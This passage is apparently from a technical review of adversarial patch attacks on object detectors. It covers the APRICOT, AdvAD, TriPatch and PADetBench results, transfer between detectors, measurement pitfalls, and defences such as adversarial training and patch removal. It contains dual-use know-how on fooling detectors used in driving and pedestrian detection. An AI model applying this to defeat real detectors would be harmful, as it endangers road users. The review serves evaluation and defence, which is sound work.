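Such complete transfer is suspicious, given how unevenly Wu and colleagues' patches transferred. If Liu and colleagues never clipped their patches, as Lee and Kolter report, the pixel values may have been extreme enough to disrupt almost any convolutional network. Their paper also reports no control patch for these tests. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a patch with valid colours transfers between datasets or detectors.

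### APRICOT: the same patches in image files and on paper

The fullest comparison of Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet comes from *APRICOT*, a public dataset of photographed patches from the MITRE Corporation, an American research non-profit. For each detector, the researchers made one round and one square patch for each of ten COCO classes, giving 60 patches in total. All three detectors were trained on COCO. Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet had ResNet-50 backbones, while SSD used the smaller MobileNet.

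All the patches were targeted. Each was optimised to make the detector report a false object of a chosen class, such as "apple", "cat" or "suitcase", where the patch was, rather than to hide real objects.

For the digital test, the researchers pasted each patch into 15 COCO images at random positions and angles. They then printed the patches 10 inches wide on matte card, and 20 volunteers photographed them with their phones in public places, indoors and outdoors. This produced 1,011 photographs, each containing one patch.

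The researchers counted a "fooling event" when the detector reported an object with a confidence above 0.30 and a box that overlapped the patch with an IoU of at least 0.10. They ignored boxes more than twice the size of the patch, since these might belong to a bench or table underneath. An event counted as targeted if its label was the intended one. The untargeted rate included events with any label, although the patches were made to produce a particular one.

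| Patch made on | Label counted | Digital: Faster R-CNN | Digital: SSD | Digital: RetinaNet | Printed: Faster R-CNN | Printed: SSD | Printed: RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | any | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Faster R-CNN | target | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| SSD | any | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| SSD | target | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
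| RetinaNet | any | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| RetinaNet | target | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

These rates are the share of patches that produced at least one false detection. They can't be converted into mAP because they don't show whether the detector still found the real objects nearby. Patches with a rate of 0.89 could leave mAP almost unchanged if their false boxes ranked below the correct ones. The published photographs can't be used to calculate mAP either, because the ordinary COCO objects in them aren't labeled.

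When any label counted as a success, patches made on SSD fooled Faster R-CNN in 71% of digital images, about as often as they fooled SSD. But the detectors frequently labelled square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts, which suggests they were often responding to the shape and bright colours. The fooling-rate test had no plain or random control patch, so it can't show how often an ordinary colourful square would have fooled the detectors.

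The targeted rates are better evidence that the pattern itself transfers, since a detector is unlikely to label a bright square a suitcase by chance. Targeted transfer is mostly poor, except that patches from Faster R-CNN produced the intended label on RetinaNet in 37% of digital images, close to the 39% for RetinaNet's own patches. The two detectors share a ResNet-50 backbone, which fits the shared-backbone explanation. But RetinaNet's patches did so in only 14% of images on Faster R-CNN, compared with 50% for that detector's own.

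### What is lost in print

For patches made for Faster R-CNN and tested on it, the untargeted rate fell from 0.89 in image files to 0.43 in photographs. Printing may not account for the whole drop, because the printed patches were also smaller. They generally covered about 2% of the image, compared with 5% to 25% for the digital patches.

*APRICOT* also divides the results by patch size. Among patches covering less than 10% of the image, the untargeted rate was 0.80 digitally and 0.41 in print. The printed patches were smaller even within this group, so the comparison only partly controls for size. In the 9 photographs where the patch covered 10% to 20% of the image, it fooled the detector every time, compared with 92% of digital images. Nine photographs are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that much of the apparent loss in print was due to the patches' smaller size.

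The two ways of scoring gave different results at steep viewing angles. Faster R-CNN detected some object at 7 of the 9 patches from its own set that volunteers photographed at more than about 45 degrees, but never the intended one. The sample is again very small, but it makes sense that foreshortening would destroy a specific pattern sooner than it would stop a bright shape from looking like a kite or an umbrella.

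Wu and colleagues looked more directly for the cause of the loss. They printed their patches as posters and photographed people holding them at 15 locations. Patches that did well in image files generally did well on posters too, but all were weaker in print. The YOLOv2 patch performed poorly when held upside down, so its effect depended on the specific pattern and not just on its colours and texture.

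Wu and colleagues then made "paper dolls" by printing COCO photographs, laying printed patches over the people in them and photographing the result. This test removes the real body, the distance and the outdoor lighting, but keeps the printer and the camera. The patches worked only slightly better on the dolls than on the posters. Because the printouts looked faithful, they mainly blame the imaging process, such as the camera's corrections, pixelation and compression.

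The doll experiment doesn't rule out one other explanation, which its researchers raise. Pasting a patch digitally may create artefacts at its edges that help the attack, and an overlaid paper patch doesn't reproduce these. Photographing a printout of an image that already contains the digital patch would keep any edge artefacts and change only the printing and imaging. The AdvAD researchers, whose digital results appear below, took such photographs but published example pictures instead of rates.

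Patches are even harder to make work on clothing. On sweatshirts, the pattern made on YOLOv2 hid the wearer from that detector in about half the photographs, but it transferred poorly to other detectors. No patch had been made on FCOS, yet it was the easiest detector to fool with posters. It was quite robust to the same kind of pattern on a shirt. The ranking of detectors by how easily transferred patches fool them can therefore change between image files, posters and cloth.

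A claim about printed patches therefore needs its own photographs, with every object annotated if the result is to be an mAP.

### Optimising on several detectors at once

Optimising a patch on several surrogate detectors can reduce overfitting to any one of them. An ensemble attack runs each patched image through all the surrogates and adds up their losses. This also adds up their gradients, which reinforces changes that work against all the surrogates more than changes that work against only one.

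Wu and colleagues trained a patch against two detectors, YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN FPN, by summing their objectness penalty over both. They compared it with a patch trained on YOLOv2 alone, using two detectors that neither patch was trained on. On Faster R-CNN C4, the two-detector patch was slightly more effective, reducing average precision for people to 20.0%, compared with 21.1% for the YOLOv2 patch. On YOLOv3 it was much less effective, leaving average precision at 39.0%, compared with 18.1%.

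A plain sum may be part of the problem. A detector with more candidate boxes or higher raw scores contributes more to the total, so it can dominate the gradient. AdvAD, the method in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, gives each of M surrogates a weight α_m and minimises

L = Σ_m α_m L_m

The weights start at 1/M. At each iteration the program updates them by

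α_m ← α_m − η ∂L/∂α_m

and then normalises them. Since L is a weighted sum, ∂L/∂α_m is simply L_m, so the detector with the largest loss loses the most weight. Suppose two detectors start at 0.5 each, with losses of 0.8 and 0.2 and a step size η of 0.1. The weights become 0.42 and 0.48, or 0.47 and 0.53 if normalising makes them add up to 1.

The paper presents this weighting as a way to stop the attack from focusing too much on detectors with large losses. But the attack minimises the loss, so the detector with the largest loss is usually the one the patch fools least. Taken literally, the rule shifts the attack away from the hardest detector, whereas a min-max attack concentrates on it. The weighting made little difference, since removing it raised mAP under attack by 0.1 to 0.4 points on each of the three test detectors.

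The researchers optimised the patches on INRIA pedestrian photographs and tested them on COCO. The table adds the YOLOv5 scores and the three-detector ensemble to the earlier results for SSD and Faster R-CNN.

| Patch optimised on | YOLOv5 | SSD | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.09 | 21.00 | 33.87 (unseen) |
| YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.61 | 32.08 (unseen) | 29.27 |
| SSD and Faster R-CNN | 28.15 (unseen) | 29.03 | 28.30 |
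| All three | 22.91 | 30.65 | 29.40 |

Detectors used to train the patch averaged 27.5% mAP under attack, about 4 points below the 31.4% average for unseen detectors. The largest benefit from including the victim in training was 11 points, for SSD, which scored 32.08% when unseen and 21.00% when the patch was trained on SSD and YOLOv5. But training on all three detectors left SSD's mAP barely lower than when it was unseen, and YOLOv5's mAP was lower when it was unseen than when the patch was trained on it and SSD. A plain grey patch leaves all three detectors between 47% and 59%, so most of the pattern's effect transferred to unseen detectors.

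AdvAD's main version used YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates, so only its SSD result measures transfer to an unseen detector. On SSD it reached 32.08%, compared with 37.47% for AdvPatch and 40.06% for T-SEA, two earlier methods that used only YOLOv5 as a surrogate. AdvAD leads on Faster R-CNN, but that comparison is unfair because only AdvAD's patch was optimised on that detector.

### TriPatch and a table that can be read two ways

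TriPatch, from *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, uses a single surrogate and tries to improve transfer by attacking several parts of the detector. One term lowers the confidence of person boxes, and another lowers their overlap with the true boxes. The third is aimed at non-maximum suppression:

L_nms = mean of log(1 + exp(IoU(B_i, B_j) − τ)) · c_i · c_j

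Here B_i and B_j are two of the most confident boxes, c_i and c_j are their confidences, and τ is the NMS threshold. According to the paper, this term can make the boxes suppress each other. But minimising it reduces the overlap between confident boxes, so fewer count as duplicates and more survive NMS. The term can still help the attack by lowering the confidences or by leaving badly placed boxes in the output.

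The researchers tested patches from eight detectors on all eight, counting only people and using each detector's output on clean images as ground truth. The header of the results table puts the attacked detectors in the rows, while the text puts them in the columns. The text is probably right, because on that reading Faster R-CNN is the hardest detector to fool, as it is under four of the five other attacks in the paper.

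On that reading, patches from the seven YOLO detectors left Faster R-CNN with 14% to 24% on COCO, while its own patch left 8.31%. If the header is right, the seven figures run from 4.5% to 29.8%, and two of the YOLO patches lowered Faster R-CNN's score more than its own patch did. The eight results for patches tested on their own surrogate are the same either way. All eight are lower on COCO than on INRIA, which contradicts the paper's statement that the attack generally works better on INRIA.

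The published tables contain no results for a plain control patch, so they can't show how much of TriPatch's apparent transfer comes from covering part of each person.

The researchers printed a patch 24 centimetres square and ran 20 trials at each combination of three angles and three distances. The furthest distance was 1.5 metres, so the results are weak evidence of how well the patch would work against a camera mounted across a street.

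### Patches made for classifiers

In a test on a single picture, the 2017 toaster patch failed against Faster R-CNN. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, ran this kind of test on a much larger scale and reported COCO mAP. They pasted ten existing patches, made to fool three image classifiers, into COCO validation images.

| Detector | No patch | With a patch | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
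| Faster R-CNN | 36.88 | 33.62 | 3.3 points, 8.8% |
| YOLOv8 | 36.69 | 33.41 | 3.3 points, 8.9% |
| YOLOv9 | 51.87 | 47.49 | 4.4 points, 8.4% |
| YOLOv10 | 38.22 | 35.20 | 3.0 points, 7.9% |
| YOLOv11 | 45.66 | 41.51 | 4.2 points, 9.1% |

Kumar and Agarwal take the drops as evidence that the patches transfer from classification to detection. But all five detectors lost nearly the same share of their mAP, 8% to 9%, despite having quite different designs. Transfer through shared features would probably have been more uneven, as it was for Wu and colleagues. One might expect such a uniform loss if the patches simply hid some objects. Grey patches in the same places would have shown how much of the 3 to 4 point drop came from the pattern, but the experiment didn't include them.

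### Do patches transfer to transformer detectors?

There is little direct evidence. *AdvSerial* tested patches worn by pedestrians and reports the share of attacks that succeeded, not mAP. In this test, patches made on YOLO detectors transferred better to Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, than to Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector. They succeeded 16.19% to 61.90% of the time on Deformable DETR and at most 29.90% of the time on Faster R-CNN. Patches made on Deformable DETR succeeded about 74% of the time on YOLO.

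The benchmark by Winter and colleagues is often the more discouraging source for attackers, since modern attacks transferred poorly to transformer-based detectors. But it covers only attacks without patches, because a patch is measured by its size and appearance, which can't be compared with the strength of faint noise. The table shows the relative loss of mAP on PASCAL VOC under OSFD, the attack that transferred best.

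| Victim | Backbone | Noise made on YOLOv3 | Noise made on Faster R-CNN | Noise made on Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 89.5% | 93.4% | 89.8% |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T (transformer) | 85.5% | 77.6% | 99.4% (white-box) |
| DINO | Swin-L (transformer) | 27.3% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

DETR has a transformer in its detection layers and still lost about 90% of its mAP. Mask R-CNN has a transformer backbone and lost about 80% to noise from convolutional detectors. Only DINO, which has both, held up well. It is also the newest and most accurate of the three and has the largest backbone, so the benchmark doesn't show which of these traits protected it. Noise from Mask R-CNN hurt DINO most. Mask R-CNN was the only surrogate with a backbone from the same Swin family, which again fits the shared-backbone explanation.

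Tests on image classifiers give mixed results. The ten patches that Kumar and Agarwal used cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, from 82.70% to 60.85%, but two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny, each lost less than 3 percentage points. *Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that patches made on convolutional object detectors carried over to transformer classifiers, but leaves the comparison with random noise and harmless patches to future work.

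A direct test would be to apply patches made on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, along with grey control patches, to two versions of DINO, one with the same ResNet-50 backbone and one with Swin. If the patches worked on the ResNet-50 version but failed on the Swin version, the protection would more likely come from the backbone. If they failed on both, it would more likely come from the detection layers or the training.

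## Comparing attacks and defences by mAP, and what to report beside it

Two published drops in mAP are rarely comparable, because the tests behind them tend to share little more than the detector's name. Liu and colleagues, for example, attacked Faster R-CNN with the untargeted DPatch on PASCAL VOC. Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, in *Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2021), pasted patches into COCO images to make Faster R-CNN report objects that weren't there. Zheng, Sun and colleagues, in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), put patches on people to hide them from it.

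| | DPatch | Gittings and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | PASCAL VOC 2007 | COCO 2017 | 1,000 photographs from INRIA and COCO |
| Classes scored | 20 | 10 | people only |
| Patch | one, 40 × 40 pixels | one, 5% to 25% of the image | one on every person |
| Clean score | 75.10 | 41.79 | 96.92 |
| Score with the patch | 2.90 | 3.86 | 46.37 |
| Drop | 72.2 points, 96% | 37.9 points, 91% | 50.6 points, 52% |

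The patches of Zheng and colleagues lowered mAP by more points than those of Gittings and colleagues, but by a much smaller share of the clean score. Neither comparison shows which patches are stronger, because the sizes, positions and classes all differ, and the IoU thresholds probably do too. Zheng and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5. Gittings and colleagues name none, but their clean score looks like an average over ten thresholds.

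The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports a clean score of 96.92% for people, which is also unusually high. Two versions of Faster R-CNN scored about 80% for people in the tests by Wu, Lim and colleagues, so the supplement's photographs were probably easier or less strictly labelled.

Nguyen and colleagues list the same obstacles in their survey. Some papers use a full dataset, others a subset or private images. Some attack every class and others only one, and attacks that query the victim have different query limits. Rerunning every attack on the same detectors would solve this, but many attacks have no public code, and the code that exists often needs incompatible versions of the same software.

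Even the names of the measures mislead. Nguyen and colleagues use "AP" for the average over classes at one IoU threshold and "mAP" for the average over several thresholds, so their AP at 0.5 is what most attack papers call mAP. "Attack success rate" is worse. Winter and colleagues give examples from attacks that don't use patches:

- EBAD counts an image if the attacked object gets the label the attacker chose, in a box with an IoU above 0.3.
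- ASC counts an object as still detected if its box has an IoU above 0.5 and a confidence above a threshold that varies from detector to detector.
- ShiftAttack counts an object if it has lost its correct box but still has a badly placed one with the right label.

A success rate of 60% means little unless the reader knows the attacker's goal and which objects or images the denominator includes.

Detectors with different clean scores pose a further problem, since neither the absolute nor the relative drop is entirely fair to both. Nguyen and colleagues suggest borrowing a measure called effective robustness from image classification:

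ρ = mAP_patch − β(mAP_clean)

Here β is the patched mAP that detectors with the same clean mAP usually reach, estimated by fitting a curve to many detectors. If the curve predicts a patched mAP of 20% for a detector with a clean mAP of 40%, and the detector actually reaches 26%, its effective robustness is 6 points. The curve is only meaningful if all the detectors were tested with the same patch procedure on the same images.

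### Measures that show how the detector failed

A few other measures help to separate the errors that mAP combines:

- The false-negative rate is FN / (FN + TP), the share of annotated objects that the detector misses. It equals 1 minus recall.
- False positives per image is the number of false boxes divided by the number of images.
- The attack success rate is the share of attacked objects or images on which the attack achieves its stated aim.
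- Per-class AP shows whether the damage is spread over the classes or concentrated in a few.

In a hypothetical example, a test set has 500 images and ten classes with 100 objects each. Without a patch, the detector finds 80 objects in every class and makes no false detections. Patch A makes it miss half of those objects. Patch B hides no objects but adds 80 false boxes to each class, all ranked above the correct ones.

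| Invented figures | No patch | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP50 | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| False positives per image | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Success rate at hiding objects | – | 50% | 0% |

Both patches halve the mAP. Patch A makes the detector miss half the objects it used to detect, while patch B leaves those detections intact but adds 800 false ones. A car that brakes for detected obstacles would behave very differently in the two cases.

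Patch A hides 400 of the 800 objects that the detector found beforehand, so its success rate is 50%. Dividing the 600 missed objects by all 1,000 objects would give 60%, but the detector had already missed 200 of the 600 before the attack. Counting every image with any error as a success doesn't work well for an untargeted attack, because ordinary detectors make at least one mistake in many crowded photographs without any patch. That count needs to be compared with the counts for clean images and for images with a control patch.

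All of these measures except AP depend on the confidence threshold. Lowering it usually reduces the false-negative rate and increases the number of false positives, so a tester should fix the threshold before the attack, ideally at the value the detector's users would choose.

"False positive rate" is best avoided. Nguyen and colleagues define it as FP / (FP + TN), where TN, the number of true negatives, would be the number of places where the detector rightly reported nothing. Those can't be counted in a photograph without first deciding what counts as a place. Winter and colleagues use the same name for the share of reported boxes that are false, which can rise without any new false boxes if the patch removes correct ones. False positives per image avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on the number of true negatives or correct boxes.

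### Aligned scenes in a simulator

In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to remove differences in test conditions by comparing physical attacks, meaning patterns meant for real objects, inside the driving simulator CARLA. A simulator lets researchers change the pattern and keep everything else the same, which is hard to do in the real world because it is nearly impossible to photograph two patches in exactly the same light from exactly the same angle.

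The benchmark covers 23 attacks and 48 detectors. The overall test has 7,200 images per attack, one for each combination of three objects, ten weather conditions, two camera heights, eight directions, five distances and three locations. Lian and colleagues also rendered the scenes without any pattern, as a clean baseline, and with random noise, as a control.

The detectors' average recall fell by up to 50% for vehicles but by less than 20% for people. Lian and colleagues suggest that the vehicle attacks were stronger because their designers optimised them for three-dimensional objects, while most attacks on person detection use flat patches. Area may also matter, since several of the vehicle attacks are camouflage patterns, which can cover far more of the object than a patch on a shirt.

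The attacks also did less damage in separate tests of single conditions than their original papers had reported. Lian and colleagues suggest that newer detectors and a wider range of conditions may explain the difference. Both changed at once, so the benchmark doesn't show how much each contributed. Still, the difference is a good reason not to assume that an mAP drop reported in an old paper will hold for a new detector.

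Their attack success rate is

ASR = 1 − M_attack / M_clean

where M is any detection score, usually recall. This is a relative drop, so an ASR of 30% doesn't mean that the attack worked on 30% of the images.

Lian and colleagues prefer recall to mAP as the main score. They reason that an attack tries to maximise the detector's error rate, and that the error rate over the annotated objects is

FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − recall

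This is true for attacks that hide objects. But the sum runs only over objects that exist, so false detections never enter it. In the invented example, the ASR based on recall would be 50% for patch A and zero for patch B. An untargeted attack counts any error as success, so recall alone is the wrong main score for it, though it makes a good companion to mAP. (The paper also describes the 0.5 in mAP50 as a confidence threshold. In COCO's evaluation it is an IoU threshold.)

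### Separating location from label

The February 2026 benchmark by Winter and colleagues keeps mAP and adds two scores. APloc is average precision calculated after merging all the classes into one, so a box counts as correct if it fits any object, whatever its label. The classification success ratio, CSR, is

CSR = Σ_c TP_c / N_GT

where TP_c is the number of objects of class c that the detector both locates and labels correctly, and N_GT is the number of annotated objects in the whole dataset.

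The benchmark tests only noise attacks, but the two scores work equally well for patches. The results for EBAD, which tries to change labels, and OSFD, which tries to cause any error, show why the scores are useful. Both attacks were made with Faster R-CNN as the source model and tested on YOLOv3. The figures below are calculated from the published clean scores and relative drops, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

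| YOLOv3 on PASCAL VOC 2007 | No attack | EBAD | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 75.8% | 23.3% | 22.4% |
| APloc | 79.6% | 65.2% | 23.9% |
| CSR | 85.8% | 50.9% | 49.1% |

EBAD and OSFD leave almost the same mAP. APloc stays fairly high under EBAD, so most of the boxes are still in the right place and the attack mainly corrupts the labels, whereas under OSFD, APloc falls sharply along with mAP.

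Judging by CSR, the detector still locates and labels about 49% of the objects correctly under OSFD. If it reported no false boxes, APloc would also be at least about 49%. It is only 23.9%, so many false or badly placed boxes must rank above the correct ones. Neither mAP nor APloc alone could have shown this, because APloc falls both when objects vanish and when false boxes appear. In the invented example, APloc would drop from 80% to 40% for either patch.

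CSR depends on localisation failures because a missed object stays in the denominator, although Winter and colleagues describe it as independent of them. Suppose that, under a patch attack, a detector places a box well on 80 of 100 objects and labels 60 of those correctly. CSR is 60%, although the detector correctly labelled 75% of the objects it located. Dividing by the number of located objects better isolates labelling accuracy, and a tester can easily report both figures.

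They also call CSR equivalent to recall over all objects, which doesn't quite match their procedure. For each object, they check only the label of the most confident box that fits. If a bicycle's most confident box is labelled "sofa" and its second "bicycle", the bicycle fails this check but counts as found in ordinary recall. CSR is closer to what someone who reads only the top label would see.

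APloc and CSR weight every object equally, rather than every class as mAP does, so on COCO a patch that hides only people would lower them far more than mAP. In the published results, FCOS and Mask R-CNN have identical APloc and CSR values throughout despite having different mAP. One row is probably a copying error, so both are best skipped.

### Three scores for a defended detector

A defence either changes the detector so that patches affect it less, or cleans the image before the detector processes it. In both cases, readers need three scores for the defended detector:

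1. Its mAP on clean images. A defence that blanked out half of every photograph would stop many patches, but it would also make the detector useless.
2. Its mAP under the original patch, which the attacker optimised on the undefended detector.
3. Its mAP under a new patch, optimised against the detector and the defence together. Researchers call this an adaptive attack.

Testing the original patch on the defended detector is a transfer test, because the patch was made for a different system. A good result shows that the old patch no longer works, but an equally harmful new one may exist.

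Adversarial training is the standard way to change the detector. The defender pastes patches into the training images and trains the detector to find the real objects, using the original correct annotations. Gittings and colleagues trained a second network to generate patches for all 80 COCO classes, and updated it alongside the detector so that the detector kept training on new patches. They reported all three scores, plus a control with random noise.

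| mAP over ten COCO classes | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | Mask R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, undefended | 41.79 | 40.64 | 45.70 |
| Clean, defended | 41.38 | 40.77 | 45.54 |
| Original patch, undefended | 3.86 | 3.52 | 4.36 |
| Original patch, defended | 33.06 | 30.94 | 40.55 |
| New patch, defended | 5.63 | 4.43 | 14.89 |
| Random noise, defended | 36.39 | 33.93 | 40.38 |

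Without the "new patch" row, the defence would look almost completely successful. The clean mAP hardly changes. Under the original patch, the defended detectors score within about 3 points of their score with a patch of random noise, so the pattern has lost almost all its effect.

The new patches undo most of this. The share of the gain that survives is

(mAP_new, defended − mAP_original, undefended) / (mAP_original, defended − mAP_original, undefended)

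Under attack, Faster R-CNN keeps 1.8 of its 29.2 points of clean mAP, or 6%, and RetinaNet keeps 3%. Mask R-CNN with the larger ResNeXt-101 backbone keeps 29%, which is more but still a large loss. The backbone alone doesn't explain the improvement, because Faster R-CNN with the same backbone keeps only 9%.

A second type of patch, with a more natural texture, exposed the weakness without a new optimisation. Patches of this type made on the original Faster R-CNN reduced the defended version's mAP to 9.71%. Gittings and colleagues think their generator never produced similar enough patches during training. The detector had apparently learned to ignore only one family of patches.

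These mAP values need to be interpreted carefully because the patches were designed to create a false object of a chosen class. The paper doesn't make clear whether each patch was scored on all ten classes or only on the class it imitates. If only that class was scored, confident false boxes could account for most of the drop in mAP, even if the detector still found every real object. The comparison between old and new patches still holds because both were scored the same way.

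### Removing the patch from the image

Patch removal leaves the detector unchanged and uses a separate program to find the patch, cover it, and pass the cleaned image to the detector. SAC finds patches with a segmentation network trained to outline them. LGS looks for areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. NutNet reconstructs the image with a network that works well only on ordinary image content, and treats the parts it reconstructs badly as patches.

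Most defences that cover the patch paint it black or grey, and some fill the area with generated background. Zheng and colleagues found that the choice makes little difference overall. Painting over an adversarial patch turns it into a plain control patch, so the mAP with a control patch is roughly the best this kind of defence can achieve.

Zheng and colleagues built the largest comparison so far, with 11 defences, 11 detectors and 94 patches from 13 attacks. They pasted each patch into 1,000 images, for a total of 94,000 patched images. Three of the 13 attacks are T-SEA with different update rules, so the set is a little less varied than 13 distinct attacks would be. The next table gives the average precision for people at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

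| | SSD | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no defence | 81.28 | 96.03 | 96.92 |
| Clean, SAC | 81.28 | 96.03 | 96.92 |
| Clean, NutNet | 79.35 | 93.35 | 95.56 |
| Patched, no defence | 16.59 | 25.84 | 46.37 |
| Patched, SAC | 46.77 | 62.20 | 65.78 |
| Patched, NutNet | 69.20 | 82.75 | 83.95 |
| Worst result over the patches, SAC | 23.69 | 39.30 | 54.10 |
| Worst result over the patches, NutNet | 66.33 | 71.18 | 75.12 |

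SAC does not lower mAP on clean images, while NutNet lowers it by 1 to 3 points, but SAC recovers much less under attack. The worst results matter as much as the averages. SSD with SAC averages 46.77%, but an attacker who picks the most damaging patch from the collection can lower that to 23.69%.

The average AP reported without a defence looks too low. In the main results, the average over all 11 detectors is 30.7% without a defence, 60.9% with SAC and 76.5% with NutNet. Zheng and colleagues also list five of the attacks separately, and the averages for those five are almost the same with SAC (61.0%) and NutNet (76.5%), but 51.9% without a defence. The two undefended figures can't both cover the same patches and detectors, because AP on the three remaining attacks made for every detector would have to be negative to bring the average down to 30.7%. With the higher baseline, SAC's gain falls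 from 30 points to 9 and NutNet's from 46 to 25.

The separate results also show that judging a defence by its gain is misleading. Zheng and colleagues report that natural-looking patches, such as GNAP's dog-like ones, get past most defences. NutNet adds only 7.0 points against GNAP, compared with 31.5 against T-SEA, but the GNAP patches were weak to begin with, so there was less mAP to recover.

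| Average precision for people | No defence | NutNet | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA patches | 36.57 | 68.03 | 31.5 |
| GNAP patches | 73.48 | 80.50 | 7.0 |

With NutNet running, the detectors still score a higher mAP against the patches that "bypass" it than against the ones it catches. The final mAP matters most to anyone relying on the detector, and the gain from the defence can only be interpreted alongside it.

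Accuracy at locating patches is another poor substitute. NAPGuard, a detector trained to find patches, outlined them far more accurately than NutNet did, yet attacks succeeded least often against NutNet. Covering things that aren't patches can also make a defence less effective. PAD, which looks for regions that don't fit their surroundings, was among the best defences against patches in image files, with an average of 76.1%. On printed patches, many other defences did better because PAD tended to mistake people for patches and cover them. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, so it can't protect live video.

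Zheng and colleagues then attacked the defences with patches made against them. They present the results as a chart, which supports a rough ranking:

- SAC and LGS lost most of their benefit easily.
- NutNet, the best defence against the original patches, was more vulnerable than DIFFender, which uses a randomised image generator.
- PAD held up well, and so, to a lesser degree, did Zmask and Jedi.

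These defences held up for different reasons, some more reassuring than others. Zmask detects unusually strong activity inside the detector, and Jedi detects unusually disordered pixels. Their protection has a good chance of lasting because a patch that avoids these signs also tends to be weaker. PAD depends on a large segmentation model whose gradients the attackers couldn't use, so they had to attack it indirectly. Its resistance may come partly from the weakness of that attack, just as YOLOv3 seemed robust when it had been tested only against the clipped DPatch. DIFFender's score had less room to fall, since it averaged only 56.2% under the original patches, and the defence also lowers the score on clean images by about 6 points.

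Certified defences come with a proof that, in the cases it covers, no patch within stated limits on size and number can defeat them, even one made against the defence. Two such defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, scored lower than NutNet in the same test. Against one T-SEA patch, Faster R-CNN scored 70.6% with DetectorGuard and 71.5% with ObjectSeeker, compared with 86.1% with NutNet and 43.7% without a defence. But these are scores under one attack, not the levels the proofs guarantee, so a fair comparison would also need the guaranteed scores.

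Retraining three defences on the new collection raised their scores by an average of 15.1 points across seven attacks. The average gain is 12.5 points without SAC's rise from 4.17% to 71.29% against AdvCloak, an attack left out of the retraining. These tests used ready-made patches. The gains are encouraging evidence that a varied collection helps against unfamiliar patterns, but they don't replace a test with patches made against the retrained defences.

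### Retraining against one patch after another

The obvious defence against a new patch is to train the detector on it too. Bayer and colleagues did this for up to five rounds with YOLOv10. In each round, they optimised patches against the latest detector, then retrained the detector with patches on about a quarter of the people in COCO's training images. That share is a compromise, because if too many people carry a patch, the detector may learn to report a person wherever there is a patch.

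In the runs with one new patch per round, the clean AP for people stayed at 58% to 59%, so retraining barely lowered it. Every retrained detector also did better against the first-round patches than the original detector did. Gittings and colleagues found the same two encouraging results.

The detectors again did poorly on the third score. When each detector trained only on the newest patch, later patches did much more damage on average than first-round ones. Training on three new patches per round helped, but the detectors appeared to forget earlier patches. A detector resisted the patches it had just trained on, but the next detector, trained on newer patches, resisted them less. Bayer and colleagues attribute this to too little variety among the patches.

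Keeping all the earlier patches in the training set stopped the forgetting. Combining this with three new patches per round gave the best scores under attack. Winter and colleagues similarly found that, for noise, training on a mixture of strong attacks with different aims gave more robustness than training on any single attack.

Bayer and colleagues point out that the detectors may score better because they have become more robust or because the optimiser has produced weaker patches. Testing the late patches on ordinary detectors helps to distinguish the two explanations. If the late patches do less damage there than the early ones did, as happened in one of the four set-ups, part of the apparent robustness probably comes from weaker patches. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone isn't enough to harden a detector efficiently against such patches.
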